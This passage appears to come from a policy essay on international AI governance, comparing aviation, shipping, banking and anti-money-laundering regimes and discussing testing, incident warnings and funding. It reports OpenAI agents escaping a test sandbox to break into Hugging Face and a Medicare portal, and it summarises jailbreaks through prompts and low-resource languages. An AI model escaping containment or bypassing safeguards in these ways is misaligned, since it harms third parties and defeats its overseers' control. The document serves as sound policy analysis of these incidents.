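Mutual recognition saves a lot of duplicate work, but it also spreads one regulator's mistake to every country that relies on that regulator. Foreign regulators had the power to refuse the plane from the start, but they had no reason to, because the regulator they trusted had missed the danger. If other governments come to rely on American tests of frontier models, they will need enough experts of their own to question the results.

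### Ships that choose their regulator

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country. That country, called the flag state, is responsible for enforcing safety rules on the ship, but it also earns registration fees and may attract owners by being lenient. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity, mostly for foreign owners. AI developers cannot change regulators this easily, because moving a company takes months, while a ship can change flags in days.

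The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes the main safety rules and audits its members, but it cannot detain a ship, while port authorities can. In 1978, the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled its oil cargo off Brittany. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, agreeing to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. They treat ships from countries outside the IMO conventions no more favourably than others, so a flag state gains nothing for its ships in these ports by refusing to join the conventions.

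An inspector who finds a serious fault can detain a ship until the owner repairs it, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban. Each day in detention can cost tens of thousands of dollars for a large ship. Paris MoU (2026) reports a detention rate of 4.18 per cent in 2025, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024, and 19 bans in 2025.

Detentions also count against the flag. The Paris MoU places each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list. It starts from an expected detention rate of 7 per cent and allows for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are

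7% × N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

For a flag with 100 inspections, the limits are about 2.3 and 11.7 detentions. A flag with two or fewer detentions is on the white list, one with twelve or more is on the black list, and one with three to eleven is on the grey list. The allowance for chance keeps a small registry from being blacklisted after one or two detentions.

The lists affect how often inspectors visit a ship. Inspectors aim to check a high-risk ship every five to six months but a low-risk one only every two to three years. Owners therefore save time by choosing a well-run flag. Registries once competed for owners through lax standards, but now they compete partly by running their flags well and advertising their place on the white list.

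Some evidence suggests that inspections work. Pierre Cariou and two co-authors studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that ships had 63 per cent fewer faults at their next inspection. Some of that drop may reflect chance, because a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better next time anyway. Asia-Pacific ports carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025 under a similar agreement. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* credits them with a fall in accidents that closely tracks the detention rate. But newer and better ships would also reduce both accidents and detentions, and this assessment comes from the organisation that coordinates the inspections.

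Port inspection is weakest against ships that avoid strict ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers, some under false flags, have carried Russian oil to buyers outside Europe. European inspectors rarely board them, although a spill in the Baltic would still reach European beaches. A developer that sells nothing in Europe is similarly beyond the reach of the EU's AI Act.

### Banks and selective adoption

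The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its decisions have no legal force. Under its first accord, in 1988, a bank with $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets needed $8 billion of capital.

The United States and Britain did much to bring about the common bank capital standard that regulators from 12 countries accepted in 1988. In January 1987, the two countries announced a joint standard for their own banks. They controlled access to the financial markets in New York and London, so Japan, whose banks held little capital, had reason to fear that its banks would have to meet a standard it had not helped to write.

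Access to the American market still gives the standards some force. Since 1991, the Federal Reserve has had to consider whether a foreign bank's home country supervises it properly before the bank can open a branch in the United States. For countries that already have access, the main pressure is peer review. Since 2012, supervisors from other countries have graded each member's rules on a four-point scale. In 2014, they gave the EU the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant". No major financial centre shut out European banks in response.

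Governments adopt the parts of the Basel banking standards that suit them. In 2019, American regulators exempted many mid-sized banks from a Basel rule on holding enough cash and easily sold assets. Silicon Valley Bank was one of them, and it collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. It is uncertain whether the rule would have saved it. Regulators agreed on the last part of the current standards in 2017, but by the end of 2025 the United States had not put it into effect and the EU had postponed the rules on trading risks.

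Large international banks have become safer by the Basel Committee's main measure, which is their highest-quality capital as a share of risk-adjusted assets. It rose from about 7 per cent in 2011 to about 13 per cent a decade later. The 2008 crisis had frightened governments and investors, who might have demanded more capital even without an international standard.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other countries evaluate each member's laws and how well they work. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to fix them go on a "grey list". The most serious cases, including Iran and North Korea, go on a separate blacklist, and FATF asks governments to take measures against those countries. In February 2026, FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the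 grey list, and in June it removed Algeria and Namibia.

An international bank that serves customers in a grey-listed country has to make more checks and risks trouble with its own regulator, so it may decide that the business is no longer worthwhile. Private companies then impose much of the penalty without a government order, even though grey-listing does not formally restrict payments.

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mainly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was gray-listed. Some of the earlier studies they review found little or no effect, but one found that bank inflows fell by around 15 to 16 per cent. Another, based on records of international payments, found that listed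 countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for a country that produces $10 billion a quarter. Their figure is smaller partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what banks had already learned during the evaluation. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

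When a country leaves the grey list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflow returns, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This gives countries more reason to avoid being listed, but weakens the reward for reform once they are on the list.

None of these estimates shows that listing reduces money laundering, and governments have found it much easier to pass laws than to make them work. According to FATF, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law by 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* notes that although 52 per cent had the necessary laws on identifying companies' real owners, only 9 per cent were achieving the intended results.

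In an experiment that tested this directly, researchers posing as customers asked firms around the world to set up anonymous companies for them, which the standards are meant to prevent. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure from richer countries, followed the rules better than those in countries such as the United States and Britain. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) later combined the experiment with data on how countries' rules changed between 1990 and 2015.

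### Four conditions, and how frontier AI meets them

These arrangements work best when inspectors can see the regulated conduct, when a state can refuse entry at a border, when access is worth a lot of money, and when a few states control enough of that access for a refusal to cause serious losses. The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol met the same conditions. How far frontier AI meets them depends heavily on what a developer does with its model.

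| | Model sold abroad | Model used only by its developer | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can others see it?** | Yes, once it is on sale | Large data centres, but not what they do | Yes |
| **Is there a border?** | Yes, though users can get around a block | Only for chips and other supplies | Not for copies |
| **Is access valuable?** | Yes | Only if the developer also sells something | Little is left to withhold |
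| **Who can refuse?** | States with large markets | States that control chips | Nobody, in practice |

The first column resembles aviation, but inspectors know better what to look for in a plane than in an AI model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness standards, and that rapid changes in capabilities make testing before release harder. An airliner's design can stay in service for decades, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months.

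The main difficulty in applying these methods to AI is that a model can do damage in a country without first passing through a point where that country could inspect it. A badly maintained ship endangers a port mostly when it comes near, and the port can then detain it. An unreleased model can do damage in a country where its developer has never offered it for sale. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, did not go through any border check. Only the developer's home government can inspect such a model before it does damage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the systems built around ICAO and the IMO but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

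### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge whether each country regulates its own developers properly, much as the FAA assesses the governments that oversee foreign airlines rather than the airlines themselves. It would check that a country had put international standards into law and could enforce them, and it might also test whether they work in practice, as FATF does.

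The proposal could therefore cover models not yet offered for sale. In one version, a certified country would have to license training projects that use more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, the companies that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would have to give the regulator details of each project in advance. Data centres would have to report frontier training and refuse to serve unlicensed companies. The 10²⁴ threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it over time.

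Certified countries would refuse an uncertified country's AI products and other goods that depended on its AI, and could stop selling it chips and models. Smaller countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them instead of paying to build a technical agency.

Each certified country enforces the restrictions under its own law, so no central body has to punish anyone. The IAIO only publishes its decisions. The strongest version of the proposal makes enforcement a condition of certification, to keep members from quietly dropping the restrictions.

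The ten-country game shows why this could help. Suppose nine countries belong to the club, and each member imposes a loss of 0.3 on the outsider at a loss of 0.1 to itself. A member that stops avoids the 0.1 loss. But if it then loses its certificate and the other eight penalise it too, it loses 0.3 from each, or 2.4 in total. Each of the eight has the same reason to keep penalising, as long as it expects the others to do so. Forgiving the offender would now take collective action, because the members would have to change the rules together. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a large market left, other members might follow until the stricter agreement collapsed.

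A 2022 study found that most international treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade or finance did better. But those treaties, like the Montreal Protocol, may have had easier problems to solve.

### Would the strongest states accept an audit?

The United States would probably fail its first assessment under an AI version of the FAA's system. The FAA puts a country in Category 2 if it lacks the laws or technical expertise to supervise its airlines. No federal law lets a regulator supervise frontier AI developers, and California's SB 53 does not give the state power to inspect models. If the United States failed, certified countries would have to refuse American AI products. Few European companies would want to give up the models they use every day, so their governments would be under pressure to certify the United States anyway or drop the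 restrictions.

Finance offers a precedent for powerful states accepting evaluation. Both the United States and China were due to host FATF evaluators in 2026, according to FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026). But powerful states may not act on the findings. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency of company ownership, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most companies to report their owners to the government, but the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025.

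An AI audit would also be more sensitive than a review of banking rules, because rival governments could use it to look for technical secrets. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections of companies to each country's regulator, and the IAIO would examine that regulator's work. This would keep foreign officials out of the laboratories, but it would mean trusting national regulators, as the world trusted the FAA over the 737 MAX. Some secrets might still come out. For example, the IAIO would need to know how efficiently the best developers train their models to set a sensible limit on computation. Governments could brief a few trusted officials in private, as they do with intelligence on nuclear programmes, but Trager and colleagues expect governments would still withhold some information that would benefit the public.

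*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) excludes military and intelligence systems because they need separate rules. The exclusion makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government could protect a dangerous project from auditors by putting it under military control. Rival states would then learn little from a certificate about the models they fear most.

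The ban on goods that depend on uncertified AI may be unworkable, because a customs officer could not tell from looking at a car whether its engineers had used a foreign chatbot to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. A ban limited to AI services and chips would be much easier to enforce, but a country that sold neither AI services nor goods the members wanted would lose only its supplies from them.

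Poorer countries may object that rich countries would write the standards and then give them bad reports, a complaint tax havens could fairly make about the rules on anonymous companies. To reduce this risk, the proposal gives countries without frontier developers seats on the IAIO's board. Countries with the most advanced AI industries might also get reserved seats, which would make them more willing to join but less likely to receive a bad report.

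Trager and colleagues suggest that a few major players could start before the rest of the world agrees. This worked in banking, where a 1987 deal between the United States and Britain brought in ten other countries within two years. The equivalent pair for AI is the United States and China. China already has a regulator that checks public AI services before release, but the United States would first have to give a regulator that power.

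## Shared testing, incident warnings and their funding

Governments that would never let each other inspect their laboratories can still share safety tests and incident warnings. A good test works in any country, and an AI agent that breaks into a server in one country may try the same thing in another. Sharing tests and warnings doesn't require an authority that can punish anyone, but it does cost money, and nobody can tax states to pay for it.

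### How an institute gets to test a model

When the ordinary version of a model refuses a request, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is only declining to use it. AI safety institutes therefore want versions with the safeguards switched off, early enough for the developer to fix what they find. In most countries, including Britain, they can request this access but can't require it. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release.

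Developers have good reason to agree to testing when it finds faults they would want to fix anyway. In 2025, the American institute found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could, about half the time, take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. It would have less reason to invite testing that could delay a release for months.

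Testers don't need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025, the American institute published tests of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety rules, one of them complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. The Chinese government has some grounds to distrust this result, because three months earlier the US Commerce Department had given the institute the job of securing American dominance of international AI standards.

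### What the joint tests found

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network has no power over developers, and its members use it mainly to compare their methods.

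| Joint exercise | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | One open model's general knowledge, invented answers and languages | Small differences in set-up can change the score |
| **February 2025** | Two open models' safeguards in ten languages | Safeguards vary between languages, and so does the reliability of automatic grading |
| **July 2025** | Agents' handling of private data, fraud and hacking tasks | Testers have to read what the agent did as well as its score |

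For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages that included Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Another AI model graded the answers, and people then checked the grades. The people and the model sometimes disagreed, so an institute that saves money by relying on a model to grade may get unreliable grades. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States, although it hosts most of the leading developers.

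Two capable institutes can get conflicting results when they test the same model. In December 2024, the American and British institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best earlier model 35 per cent. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of which it had developed privately. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 per cent and the best earlier model 46 per cent. Governments that each read only one institute's result could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether o1 was better at hacking than earlier models.

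Part of the difference may be chance. If a model solves a share p of N challenges, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

If a model solves 45 per cent of 40 challenges, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, so the model's true success rate on such challenges could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent. Reducing the margin to plus or minus 5 points would take about 380 challenges. Hard challenges are expensive to write, so institutes that pool theirs can measure a model much more precisely than any of them could alone. But developers may train on public challenges, which would make later scores meaningless, so the institutes have to share theirs privately.

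### Accepting another country's results

Mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's test results, would go further than joint exercises. No two governments are publicly known to do this for frontier models. In 2023, Singapore and the United States published a document showing how the terms of their voluntary AI risk frameworks correspond, but neither accepts the other's test results for a model.

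The closest working example is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 countries accept each other's security certificates for computer products such as firewalls and smart cards. Since 2014, this has normally applied only to the lower levels of assurance. For the more demanding levels, where frontier models would belong, countries mostly rely on their own laboratories or on smaller regional agreements.

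To recognise each other's tests, governments would first have to agree on the test and its set-up, including the model version, the tools the model gets and the number of attempts. They would also need to know that the foreign institute running the test is competent. They could check this by hiding a fault in a small open model, sending it to every institute and seeing which ones find it. Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water already take part in similar blind comparisons.

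Even then, a certificate is only useful where a law requires one. Neither California nor Britain makes developers pass a government test, so neither has a test that a foreign one could replace. The EU could accept foreign tests as part of the evidence that developers send to its AI Office. Its AI Act already allows for agreements that let foreign bodies assess high-risk systems, but these agreements don't cover the duties on frontier models.

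Recognising another country's tests also reduces safety, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two institutes each miss a given dangerous fault 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The fault would go unnoticed only 4 per cent of the time if both tested the model, but 20 per cent of the time if one relied on the other's test. Governments would do better to recognise each other's routine tests but repeat the tests for the worst dangers.

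### The break-in at Hugging Face

Even a good test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see how far the agents could go, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. An unreleased model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

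OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that agents had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. Around the same time, agents began to find login details for Hugging Face, though OpenAI thinks this was unrelated to the later breach. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents used Artifactory, a program that stores and supplies software packages, to message each other in May, and caused an outage by compromising it in early July. They then got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

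| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| **26 May** | Agents reach the internet from a test | A team at OpenAI |
| **9 July** | First recorded action of the attack | Nobody, as far as is known |
| **11 July** | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems | Unclear |
| **13 July** | Hugging Face cuts off access | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
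| **19 July** | OpenAI identifies the attack on Artifactory | OpenAI, in part |
| **20 July** | The companies compare notes | Both companies |
| **21 July** | OpenAI admits responsibility | The public |

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is the source for the dates of the attack itself, and it counts 17,613 separate actions in Hugging Face's records. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the agents could try so many routes so quickly that a few successes were enough. The agents gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

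The two companies discovered almost by accident that they were dealing with the same incident. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, apparently without suspecting its own agents. On 20 July, it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face login details that its investigators had found. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised what had happened.

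Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the case, but only the events between 7 and 13 July. They produced 91 pages on those seven days. The review period excluded the parts of the case that matter most for a warning system: the warning signs in May and the week OpenAI took to recognise its own agents.

### Noticing, understanding and telling

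A warning can be late because nobody notices the incident, nobody understands it, or those who understand it don't tell anyone. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the intrusion for about a month before it told Australia. In the Hugging Face case, it told the victim on the day it understood the incident, but Hugging Face had ended the attack a week earlier. A legal deadline helps when a developer knows about an incident and hasn't reported it, but does little when the developer doesn't yet understand what happened. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that is slow to investigate also gets a later deadline.

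In the Paris call, OpenAI promised early warnings, though BetaKit notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce this. If the promise had applied in May, it would have helped only if OpenAI considered an agent's escape onto the internet serious despite no known damage. A warning about the flaw that the agents used in May could have led OpenAI to suspend the tests and Hugging Face to watch for intruders, but it would not have closed the different flaw they used in July.

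International warnings of nuclear accidents began in a similar way. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing until workers at a Swedish power station noticed radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to give immediate notice of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Investigators can use wind data to trace radiation to its source, but an AI agent's traffic may not show who owns it. Warnings would be faster if agents carried a verifiable mark of their owner, at least when the owner was not trying to hide.

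Countries and companies may also suffer for reporting incidents honestly. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. The United States deals with this problem in aviation by rewarding reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators could likewise lower an AI developer's fine if the developer warned the victim of an incident within a day, and raise the fine if the victim found out first.

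### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent that broke into a Chinese power company from an American data centre could look like an act of war. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes it as covering incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip controls. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to give anything up.

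Less than a week later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel and a dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They left the details for their next meeting. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. VOA reported that in mid-November the channel was still not operating and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

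The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not visibly settle these questions. Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

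Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. As far as is publicly known, the incident channel has not yet opened.

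Setting up a hotline is mostly a coordination problem, because both countries want to avoid a war that neither intended. Using it is harder, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call to say that it was an accident. The call alone therefore proves little. The caller would have to add something that an attacker would not give away, such as the agent's activity logs or the login details it had stolen. Shutting the agent down while the other side watched its traffic stop would also help.

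A warning channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff who already knew each other might survive a political quarrel better than one between ministers.

Chinese developers also have reason to stay silent about incidents, because they fear damaging the reputations they are still trying to build abroad, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP (Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026)). In October, researchers with roots in California reported a fleet of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations, but that it had found no deliberate targeting. Nobody has said whether an event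 like this would warrant a call between governments. Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange testing methods (The Standard's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), which might be easier because a government can share a test without admitting a failure.

### Plans for the day prevention fails

Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam thinks that governments and developers spend too little on what happens after an accident. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention should remain the priority but notes that even 99 per cent reliability would probably not contain every failure. If a developer ran 100 independent hacking tests, each with a 99 per cent chance of staying contained, the chance of at least one escape would be

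1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

He attributes the neglect to free-riding. Everyone benefits from the ability to respond, but the burden falls on whoever keeps staff on standby, slows development or limits where its models can run. Developers also like to keep their plans vague, since a written trigger reduces their freedom to act and their bargaining power with regulators. Their policies cover in some detail when they would withhold a model, but include little about what they would do if, for instance, a model copied itself to outside computers but then failed to improve itself. In a crisis, the people who have to cooperate would be discussing how to respond for the first time.

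Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The public authority running the registry would compare the plans and look for gaps. If a developer planned to ask its cloud provider to shut down a runaway agent, and the provider planned to wait for a court order, they would learn of the conflict before an incident. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential.

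One clear advantage of the registry over a treaty on safe development is that its members don't have to agree on how likely a disaster is. A government that thinks the risk is tiny can still say what it would do. The plans would also make cooperation easier by giving each side some idea of how the others would react. With such a plan, OpenAI might have promised to suspend every hacking test once an agent reached the internet and to warn the owner of any login details the agent found. That trigger would have applied on 26 May.

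Plans are easy to write, so Mengesha would attach consequences to them. Developers with good plans could get lighter regulation, public computing resources or government contracts. They could also deposit a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. A national government could do all of this, but no international body could seize the bond of a developer that refused to pay. Between countries, the registry would have to start as a voluntary exchange. Mengesha argues that such a scheme should be compared with having no coordination, and by that standard even exchanging phone numbers and triggers would be an improvement. The exchange would have to keep some details secret, because attackers could also use a list of what defenders will do.

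### What the institutes spend

Public testers have tiny budgets next to the companies they test.

| | Published funding | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| **British institute** | £66 million a year | $88 million |
| **American institute** | Up to $10 million for 2024 | $10 million |
| **Canadian institute** | C$50 million over five years | $7 million |
| **OpenAI's computing for research and training** | Estimate for 2024 by Epoch AI, a research group | $5 billion |

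Britain thus spends several times as much as the United States, although most of the models come from American companies. The American institute's $10 million was 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's estimated spending on research computing that year. The practical gap is somewhat smaller, because testing a model costs much less than training it and institutes can borrow staff and computers from other agencies. But institutes and developers hire from the same small group of experts, and developers can pay far more.

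### Four ways to pay

The first option is to set each state's share by a formula. The United Nations divides its regular budget this way, mainly according to national income, with a minimum share of 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 22 per cent. For 2025–27, the United States' share is the maximum and China's is 20 per cent. If a joint testing budget of $200 million used the same scale, the United States would owe $44 million, China $40 million and the poorest states $2,000 each. A fixed share discourages free-riding, as it seems to have done for NATO's shared infrastructure. But states that fall behind on payments face little penalty beyond losing their vote in the General Assembly once they are two years in arrears. At the end of 2025, members owed the regular budget almost $1.6 billion, a record.

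Voluntary pledges are easier to start but less reliable. The British institute's Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI under control, began in 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities, including Canada's institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Donors like to choose what they pay for. WHO came to depend on donations for over 80 per cent of its budget, with much of that money reserved for particular projects, and in 2022 its members agreed to raise their fixed dues. For AI, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* points to a report by the UN secretary-general on voluntary finance for countries that lack AI skills and computing power. In February 2026, he asked for $3 billion for a global fund. The request and the fund are both more about access to AI than safety.

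A levy on developers would make those who create the risk pay for the tests. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a combined revenue of $200 billion would raise the whole $200 million. The treaties on compensation for oil spills show that an international levy can work without a world government. Governments report which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, those companies pay directly into an international fund, and each state makes its own companies comply.

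However, a powerful state can block such a levy. In October 2025, governments postponed a decision on charging ships for their emissions after the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions. The money from a levy also has to pass through a public fund that developers don't control, or the testers will depend on the goodwill of the companies they test.

The fourth method refunds contributors according to what they do. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler, 2021) designed it for climate policy. Each member pays an initial fee into an invested fund. The fund then pays regular refunds to members, with larger ones for those that have cut more emissions. A country that leaves loses its claim on the money.

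In the earlier example, countries A, B and C value a unit of safety at 5, 3 and 2, and the best outcome requires 10 units from each. The fund can achieve this by paying each country the difference between 10 and its own value for every unit it supplies, so A receives 5 per unit, B 7 and C 8.

| | Fee paid in | Refund for 10 units | Payoff in the club | Payoff if it alone stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
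| **A** | 87 | 50 | 63 | 62.5 |
| **B** | 63 | 70 | 47 | 46.5 |
| **C** | 50 | 80 | 40 | 34 |

The last column assumes that the two remaining members scale back their efforts to suit only themselves. On these terms all three countries join, and once the money is in the fund, none of them gains by doing less than 10 units. The members can bargain over the fees to share the gains fairly without weakening anyone's reason to act, because how much each country does depends on the refunds.

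Getting countries to make the first payment is the difficult step. Each country is more tempted to stay out when the club has many members, so Gersbach and colleagues make the club less ambitious. In their simulation with 12 regions, a climate club with modest goals that covered the whole world needed an initial fund of less than 0.5 per cent of world GDP. They reject an earlier proposal, in which the scheme collapses unless every country pays, because of the renegotiation problem that Barrett raised.

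For AI, measuring the work would be a greater problem than the size of the fund. A ton of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, but tests vary in difficulty, and an institute paid per test would write many easy ones. The fund could instead pay for faults that another institute had confirmed, or for hours of testing that outsiders had checked. The United States and China would also have to keep the money where neither could freeze it.

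### Who pays for the poorer countries

One rich state can have good reason to fund testing research by itself. If a new set of tests is worth more to Britain than it costs, Britain will pay for it even if every other country uses it free. The British institute already does something similar with Inspect, its software for running tests, which it publishes for anyone to use. The main risk is that such funding crowds out spending by others.

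Help for poorer states is different because each donor gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose every UN member needs an office that can receive an AI warning at any hour and act on it. If each office employed five people at an average of $50,000 a year, the 193 offices would cost about $48 million a year, a little over half the British institute's budget. If this were worth $5 million to each of 15 rich countries, they would gain $75 million together, but none would pay $48 million alone. They would need a formula for sharing the cost or a common fund, as the ozone treaty's donors did.

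Some of this work does protect the donors directly. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the same requests in English. An attacker anywhere can use a translation program, so weak safeguards in Zulu put people in every country at risk. Rich states therefore have a selfish reason to pay Zulu speakers to test models, but much less reason to pay for the staff who would protect a hospital in Durban.

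Those staff determine whether a warning is useful. Australia is rich and has its own AI safety institute, yet OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for almost 36 hours. In a country with no one assigned to handle such warnings, it might never have been read.
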